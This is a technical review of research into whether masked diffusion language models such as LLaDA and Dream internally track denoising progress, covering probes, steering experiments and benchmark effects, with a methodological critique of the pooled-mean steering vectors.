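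These results show that models don't need a separate time input, but not that they don't use τ. The theorem shows only that s adds nothing to the information in the input, which includes τ. A model without a time input might do well because it doesn't need τ, or because it counts the masks itself. Perplexity can't distinguish these explanations, and model builders have appealed to both. Nie and colleagues leave the time out of LLaDA because the ideal prediction doesn't depend on it. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) describes a model that leaves the time out on the assumption that it is "implicitly encoded through the input data corruption".

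The theorem also describes a perfect predictor, and real networks are not perfect. A network that can't compute exactly what the visible tokens imply might predict better by spreading its probabilities widely when few tokens are visible and concentrating them when many are. In that case, τ would be a useful shortcut.

Estimating the noise level is more useful for an image model than for a masked text model. A small pale dot in a photograph of the night sky is probably a star if the noise is weak, but could easily be noise if the noise is strong. The best correction therefore depends on the noise level, which a model can usually estimate from the rest of the picture. In 2025, Sun and colleagues removed the noise-level input from a range of image models. Most of them got only moderately worse, and some improved. Masked text doesn't have this ambiguity, because every token is either the original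 or obviously a mask. These results are therefore good evidence that networks can work without the noise level as an input, but weak evidence that a text model would estimate it.

### Searches for response length

Researchers have also looked for signs that models anticipate how long a response will be. Rossi, Cirò and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware*, ran LLaDA for a single step on a prompt followed only by masks, and recorded the probability of an end-of-sequence token at each position. If φⱼ is that probability at position j of the response, they estimate the chance that the response has ended by position ℓ as

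1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φ_ℓ).

If the probabilities of the response ending at the first three positions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the chance that it has ended by the third is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.91. They cut off the window at the first position where this chance reached a threshold, such as 0.9, and then generated the response as usual.

On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, this cut computation by 98% and raised accuracy from 48% to 55%. On GSM8K, it halved computation with no statistically significant change in accuracy (56% to 55%). *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of probabilities to calculate an expected length before generation starts.

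As a control, Rossi and colleagues gave IFEval prompts window lengths drawn at random from the predictions for other benchmarks, and these worked less well. They conclude that the predictions are specific to each prompt. But they never swapped lengths between IFEval prompts, so the control supports only the weaker claim that the predictions suit the type of task.

The length signal also differs from τ, which is always 0 at the first step, whatever length the model expects. And the method uses the model's output, which the model was explicitly trained to fill with end-of-sequence tokens, so it provides little evidence about how the activations represent length.

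Researchers have studied the activations themselves in left-to-right models. Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes on a prompt's activations could predict properties of the response, including its length, before the model had written any of it. In the same year, Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf found that reasoning models represent how far along they are in their reasoning, and that changing this representation could shorten the reasoning. Response length and reasoning progress both depend on text that doesn't exist yet, so the model has to anticipate them. τ requires only a count of what is already there, so finding it would be less surprising and would be weaker evidence of planning.

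### Does the number of masks matter?

The most direct sign that masks affect a diffusion model's predictions comes from Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025), in *Masks Can Be Distracting*. They gave models questions with single-token answers, such as which of three words is an adjective. Each prompt contained 10 examples of the task mixed with 40 irrelevant ones. They added extra masks after the answer's position, ran the model for one step and looked only at its answer.

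The extra masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in the base version of LLaDA and up to 27 in the fine-tuned version, although they contain no information about the answer and should hardly affect an ideal predictor. Adding dots instead of masks lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. The answer's score was also far more sensitive to small changes in the masks' starting vectors than in those of ordinary tokens. Dream was more robust, losing 6 to 8 points with about 20 extra masks, and dots affected it about as much as masks did.

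LLaDA's problem largely disappeared when it filled in the extra masks over 40 steps before the researchers checked the answer. Piskorz and colleagues also made the model much less sensitive to the number of extra masks through further training, in which they showed it the same text with two different numbers of extra masks and penalised differences between its predictions.

So LLaDA does depart from the ideal predictor in the theorem, and the masks cause this. But the main experiment didn't vary τ. Whether there was one mask or fifty, no response token was visible, so τ was always 0. The model may have responded to the number of masks or to their share of the whole input. It may also have kept no count of any kind, if the masks simply drew attention away from the examples.

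Changing the masks can't show whether a model uses τ, because it always changes the information available to attention too. A better test is to keep the text fixed and change only the model's internal estimate of τ, if it has one.

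## What did the search for denoising progress find?

In July 2026, Rulli and colleagues reported a test of this kind on Dream and LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA with further training on preferences. They looked for an internal estimate of τ, then tried to change it while keeping the text the same. They concluded that both models represent denoising progress and that this representation affects their predictions. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, at least if "represent" means that a probe can read τ. The second conclusion is much harder to judge because it rests on steering vectors that mix masked and visible tokens.

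### Reading τ from a single token

Rulli and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to estimate τ from a single token's activation. Each probe is a neural network with five hidden layers and, for LLaDA, about 10 million weights. They used 300 responses for training and another 100 for validation. They varied the response length and the number of steps so that a given τ didn't always correspond to the same number of masks.

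In LLaDA, R² was above 0.5 at every layer, but only slightly above that in the deepest ones, where the typical error was about 0.2. The results for Dream were similar.

Zero is the wrong baseline for a probe trained on all tokens, because knowing whether a token is a mask already says something about τ. If τ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a randomly chosen mask comes from a text with an average τ of 1/3, and a randomly chosen visible token comes from a text with an average τ of 2/3. A probe that detected only the type of token, and guessed 1/3 or 2/3 accordingly, would have an R² of

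(1/6)² / (1/12) = 1/3,

where 1/6 is the distance of each guess from the overall average and 1/12 is the variance of τ.

Rulli and colleagues also trained separate probes on masks and on visible tokens, which removes this problem. The two kinds of probe worked about equally well, with the mask probes slightly ahead, so something besides the type of token must vary with τ. Every mask starts with the same vector, so a mask's information about τ has to come from other tokens through attention.

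Through attention, a mask might pick up how many of its neighbours are masked, which usually correlates with τ, rather than τ itself. The order in which the models fill in a response gives further hints. Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that, when the program picks the most certain predictions first, diffusion models tend to start with end-of-sequence tokens, line breaks and punctuation, and to fill in both ends of a response before the middle. A visible comma is therefore a sign of an early step if few other words are visible, and a mask that remains late in the process is probably near the middle.

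Rulli and colleagues don't report the usual control probes on shuffled labels, on untrained copies of the models or on position alone. The untrained copies matter most, because without them we know that τ is readable but not how much of this is due to training.

### Linear probes lose the signal

Rulli and colleagues also trained linear probes, which pass a weighted sum through a function that keeps the output between 0 and 1. These probes predicted τ well in the early and middle layers of both models. After that, they got worse much faster than the nonlinear probes, and in the last layers they did no better than always guessing the average τ. For LLaDA, a linear probe trained only on visible tokens did noticeably worse than one trained on masks.

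The usual claim about concept directions therefore holds for τ in the first part of the network, provided the missing controls don't overturn the result. Rulli and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers still contain the information, but increasingly in a form that a single weighted sum can't recover. They may be right, but a network with 10 million weights could also be calculating τ from several other things in the activation, such as the predicted word and how certain the prediction is.

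### Average activations as a clock

To prepare for steering, the researchers divided progress into 100 bins and averaged all response activations in each bin, separately for each layer. This gave 3,200 mean vectors for LLaDA's 32 layers and 2,800 for Dream's 28.

They then gave these means to the probes they had already trained. The probes' estimates rose almost in step with the bin number, with a correlation of 0.976 for LLaDA and 0.962 for Dream. Even a noisy probe can look precise when tested on averages, which can make these correlations look much more impressive than an R² of 0.5.

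The correlation would also be high if the probe detected only whether a token was a mask or visible. As τ rises, masks steadily make up less of each average and visible tokens make up more. A linear detector of token type would follow this change with a correlation of 1.

### Steering towards an earlier or later step

Let μ_t be the mean vector for the current bin and μ_t̂ the one for the bin the researchers want the model to act as if it were in. They changed every token's activation at one layer to

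h_new = h − μ_t + μ_t̂.

Three quantities measured the effect on the model's token probabilities. Confidence is the probability of the most likely token. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and is zero when one token gets all of it. KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far the new probabilities q are from the original probabilities p, and is zero when they are the same.

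Suppose a model gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, and steering changes this to 0.9 and 0.1. Confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33, and the KL divergence is 0.51.

Steering had the strongest effects near the end of the network. The main results are for layer 29 of LLaDA and layer 25 of Dream. Steering towards a later bin raised confidence and lowered entropy, and steering towards an earlier bin did the opposite. The KL divergence grew roughly in proportion to the distance between the current bin and the target bin. In LLaDA, these effects looked the same for responses of 64 and 128 tokens.

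As a control, the researchers added random vectors of the same length. They drew these mostly from directions along which activations normally vary, which makes the comparison stricter. The random vectors produced about half the KL divergence and no consistent trend in confidence or entropy.

KL grew in proportion to distance, so a random vector disturbed the output about as much as steering τ half as far, which is a large effect for a random change. The consistent trend is more interesting, but part of its contrast with the control is to be expected. Random vectors are equally likely to point in opposite directions, so their effects on confidence tend to cancel out in an average. Another fixed direction, such as the difference between two topics, would have been a better control.

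The result is also limited because steering at layers 29 and 25 acts on predictions that the model has largely formed already. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) converted activations at intermediate layers directly into token predictions. These abruptly began to match the final text around layer 26 in LLaDA and layer 22 in Dream. Steering after that point may change how certain the predictions are without changing any estimate of progress that the model used to make them.

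### The problem with pooling masks and visible tokens

Each mean vector combines two groups whose shares depend on τ by definition. If M(τ) is the average activation of the masks and V(τ) is that of the visible response tokens, the pooled mean is

μ(τ) = (1 − τ)·M(τ) + τ·V(τ).

Suppose masks average (0, 0) and visible tokens average (10, 0) at every stage. The pooled mean is then 0.7·(0, 0) + 0.3·(10, 0) = (3, 0) at τ = 0.3, and (8, 0) at τ = 0.8. The pooled means lie along a line in order of τ, even though no token contains any information about τ beyond whether it is masked or visible.

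Steering from 0.3 to 0.8 adds (5, 0) to every token. This moves a typical mask from (0, 0) to (5, 0), halfway to where visible tokens started, and a typical visible token from (10, 0) to (15, 0). So the intervention makes masks more like visible tokens, which is different from giving the model a signal that more of the response is done.

Steering towards a later bin could still raise confidence. At a visible position, the model can copy the visible word. Zhou and colleagues found that Dream's predictions at these positions matched the visible word up to 97.6% of the time, although this fell to 66.4% by the last step. If the activations of visible tokens lead to confident predictions, pushing a mask's activations towards them may make its prediction more confident too. Steering towards an earlier bin would lower confidence. Rulli and colleagues found both effects.

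This objection doesn't apply to decoding with the separate probes, because a probe trained only on masks can't benefit from the difference between masks and visible tokens. It still applies to the steering tests, which all use pooled means and apply the same change to every token.

Masked and visible tokens seem to differ. Zhou and colleagues averaged activations separately for each group, using small sets of SAE features related to topic, sentiment and style. In LLaDA, topic features were more active on masked tokens at layers 8 to 14 and more active on visible tokens in deeper layers. In Dream, the two groups had similar averages for about the first three quarters of generation. These results cover only a few features, so we can't tell how much of the pooled difference comes from the changing shares of masked and visible tokens.

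The linear probes provide some evidence against the simplest version of the objection. If masks sat tightly around (0, 0) and visible tokens around (10, 0), a linear probe on all tokens would reach an R² of about 1/3 just by distinguishing masks from visible tokens. In the last layers, its R² was about zero, so the two groups must overlap heavily there, at least as far as the trained linear probe could detect. Overlapping groups can still have different averages, though. If individual tokens scatter around the two averages with a standard deviation of 50, the probe's R² falls to about 0.003, while the pooled mean still moves from (0, 0) to (10, 0).

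One could fix this by computing the averages separately and steering only the masks, adding M(t̂) − M(t). In the example, this vector is zero, so steering has no effect, as it should if no mask encodes progress. If the masks' average were (0, 2τ), steering from 0.3 to 0.8 would add (0, 1). A predictable change in confidence would then be much better evidence that the model uses information about progress, though the vector could still include other things that change with τ.

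### Two components and a parabola

The mean vectors vary mostly along one direction. In most layers, the first principal component accounts for over 90% of their variance, and a plot of the first two components looks like a parabola.

To see which part of the steering vector mattered, Rulli and colleagues split it into one part within the plane of these two components and another at right angles to it. They stretched both parts to the length of the original vector so that only their directions differed. The part within the plane closely reproduced the full effect, and even the first component alone came near it. The other part had little effect and showed no clear trend.

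So the plane contains whatever makes steering work, but this result doesn't identify it. In the example with masks at (0, 0) and visible tokens at (10, 0), the first component is exactly the difference between the two types of token. Steering along it would reproduce the full effect, and steering at right angles to it would not.

The bend is more informative. If M and V never changed, the pooled means would lie on a straight line, so at least one of them must depend on τ. It doesn't have to depend on τ in the way a clock would, though. Suppose the masks stay at (0, 0) while the visible tokens' average drifts from (10, 4) at the start to (10, 0) at the end, perhaps because punctuation comes first and ordinary words later. Then V(τ) = (10, 4(1 − τ)), and the pooled mean is

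(10τ, 4τ(1 − τ)).

The curve is an exact parabola, and its first component accounts for about 99% of the variance. Smoothly ordered points often form an arch anyway, but this one is much flatter than the arch of a long random walk, where the first component accounts for 61%.

Rulli and colleagues compare the shape to the curves for character counts and historical years. Those curves also come from averages, but each average is over activations from text with the same count or year. Here, the average for a given τ combines masks and words that have little else in common.

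### One shape in many layers

The parabola looks almost the same in every layer of LLaDA. The researchers rescaled each layer's two components to the same mean and variance, averaged the resulting curves, and found that each layer's curve stayed within about 0.1 of the average. Dream has a similar shared curve, except that the first and last bins lie far from the others and vary more between layers.

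This doesn't mean that the layers use the same directions, because PCA chooses new axes for each layer and the rescaling removes differences in size. Rulli and colleagues subtracted each layer's average, then calculated the cosine similarity between different layers' vectors for the same bin. Most of LLaDA's layers agreed closely, but layer 32 was nearly orthogonal to the rest. Dream's layers fell into three blocks (1–6, 7–20 and 21–27), with high similarity within each block and much less between them, and its last layer again differed from the others.

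Layers should agree to some extent, because each one adds its updates to the vector it received. The breaks between Dream's blocks are therefore more surprising than the agreement within them. Because of these breaks, a vector that represents "half finished" at layer 10 might not represent the same thing at layer 25. Rulli and colleagues suggest that vectors from closely aligned layers would have similar effects if swapped, but they don't report testing this.

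The researchers averaged the attention and feed-forward updates separately in each layer. For a given bin, the two averages tended to point in opposite directions. In layer 29 of LLaDA, the attention average for one end of the denoising process resembled the feed-forward average for the other end. They suggest that this opposition may help the model correct errors in the signal.

### Does the model correct an early change?

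Steering the early layers had little more effect than adding random vectors. This is some evidence against the idea that the model estimates τ early and uses the estimate later, because changing the estimate before the model uses it should then have a large effect.

Rulli and colleagues propose that later layers recompute τ and correct the change. To test this, they steered at layer 6 and applied the probes to later layers. The difference between the steered and unsteered estimates shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the end of the network. The main exception was steering towards the final bin, which sometimes changed the estimates as late as layer 31, mostly at early denoising steps, when the false signal that the response was finished was furthest from the truth.

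Recalculation is plausible because the masks are still in the input, and each layer can attend to them again. But models also dampen many changes unrelated to τ, as Janiak and colleagues showed by finding flat regions around natural activations. To tell a correction specific to τ from general damping, we would need to measure how quickly the same network removes other changes of equal size, such as a false topic. The measure of drift could also miss some of the change because it averages the probes' estimates over all tokens before comparing them, so an increase on masks and an equal decrease on visible tokens would cancel out.

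### Effects on finished answers

Changes in confidence matter more if they change what the model writes, so the researchers steered both models towards fixed bins while the models worked on school maths problems (GSM8K), coding problems (HumanEval) and yes-or-no questions that need several facts (StrategyQA). The table shows the scores.

| Model and test | No steering | Bin 1 | Bin 25 | Bin 50 | Bin 75 | Bin 100 |
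|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 84.3 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 44.5 | 41.6 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| LLaDA, StrategyQA | 69.5 | 63.1 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 65.3 | 69.2 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 68.8 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.9 | 23.1 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 35.0 | 28.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 | 29.4 | 23.8 |
| Dream, StrategyQA | 68.3 | 67.2 | 66.3 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

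LLaDA still solved 81% of the maths problems when its activations at layer 29 indicated that the response was already finished. If those activations carry an estimate of progress, the estimate doesn't seem to have to be correct at that layer for the model to do well. This is compatible with the changes in confidence, because a program that keeps the most confident predictions at each step uses only their ranking, and raising the confidence of every prediction by a similar amount leaves the ranking unchanged.

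Dream was more sensitive to steering. Steering towards bin 100 reduced its maths score to 23.1%, mostly because the model produced end-of-sequence tokens too early and then filled the rest of the response with them. Rulli and colleagues conclude that the signal carries information about which words are likely at each stage, as well as about progress.

The pooled averages are another possible explanation. The average for bin 100 consists almost entirely of visible tokens, many of them end-of-sequence tokens if the answers are short. Adding this average could push the model towards ending the text even if the average contained no information about progress. Neither explanation accounts for LLaDA being hardly affected, or for Dream also losing 17 points on maths when steered towards bin 1. There are no scores for random vectors, so some of these losses could come from any disturbance to the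 model.

### Other features change over time too

Other things besides denoising progress also change predictably while these models write. Zhou and colleagues studied when topic, sentiment and style take shape in LLaDA, Dream and two smaller diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD. They generated 5,000 texts with each model, recorded the relevant SAE features at every step, and measured what share of each feature's total rise happened in each eighth of the process.

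In MDLM, the topic features completed half of their rise within the first 2% of denoising steps, while sentiment took 23%. In the deepest LLaDA layer studied, 72% of the rise for sentiment came in the first eighth of the steps, compared with about 27–35% for topic and style. In Dream, all three rose only in the last quarter of the steps.

If the features for sentiment, topic and style grow at different times, a probe could roughly estimate τ from the strengths of all three. The nonlinear probes might partly be doing this, in which case they could work without the model having a separate representation of τ.

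Rulli and colleagues overstate the difference between their signal, which persists throughout generation, and these results, which they summarise as showing that concepts are steerable only at particular stages. Zhou and colleagues compared uniform steering, which applies equal strength at every step, with an adaptive method that concentrates on the steps where a feature is rising. The table shows averages for steering one attribute at a time. The attribute score is a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended attribute, and another language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

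| Model | Attribute score: none / uniform / adaptive | Fluency: none / uniform / adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2 / 89.5 / 89.1 | 2.32 / 2.06 / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4 / 97.7 / 89.1 | 2.23 / 2.00 / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1 / 95.0 / 84.8 | 3.56 / 2.56 / 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8 / 99.5 / 98.8 | 3.75 / 2.05 / 2.21 |

Uniform steering controls the attributes at least as well as adaptive steering, but it damages the text more. At equal attribute scores, adaptive steering gave better text 82% of the time. The stage therefore matters more for how much steering damages the text than for whether steering is possible.

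The later paper *TRACESTEER* (2026) makes steering depend on the step in a different way. It trains a small network to build a new steering vector at every step and for every position, using the model's previous prediction and current activations. The method aims to reduce false statements and doesn't test whether the model represents progress.

### What remains untested

Rulli and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. They studied only two models, both trained with similar losses. They didn't study block-diffusion models, which generate text one block at a time, or small models trained from scratch, where they could have watched the signal develop.

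They also didn't identify which attention heads and neurons compute the signal. These components could count masks, combine other properties of the text, or do something else that correlates with τ. For character counts, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues traced how individual heads add up token lengths.

The steering results are averages over whole responses, and the researchers didn't examine which words changed. If the model represented progress in general, we might expect steering to affect uncertain words most and leave near-certain ones alone, whereas if the vectors mainly promote endings and common words, the changes should be concentrated in those. No one seems to have published a replication or a reply yet, so researchers still need to steer the masks separately and make this word-by-word comparison.
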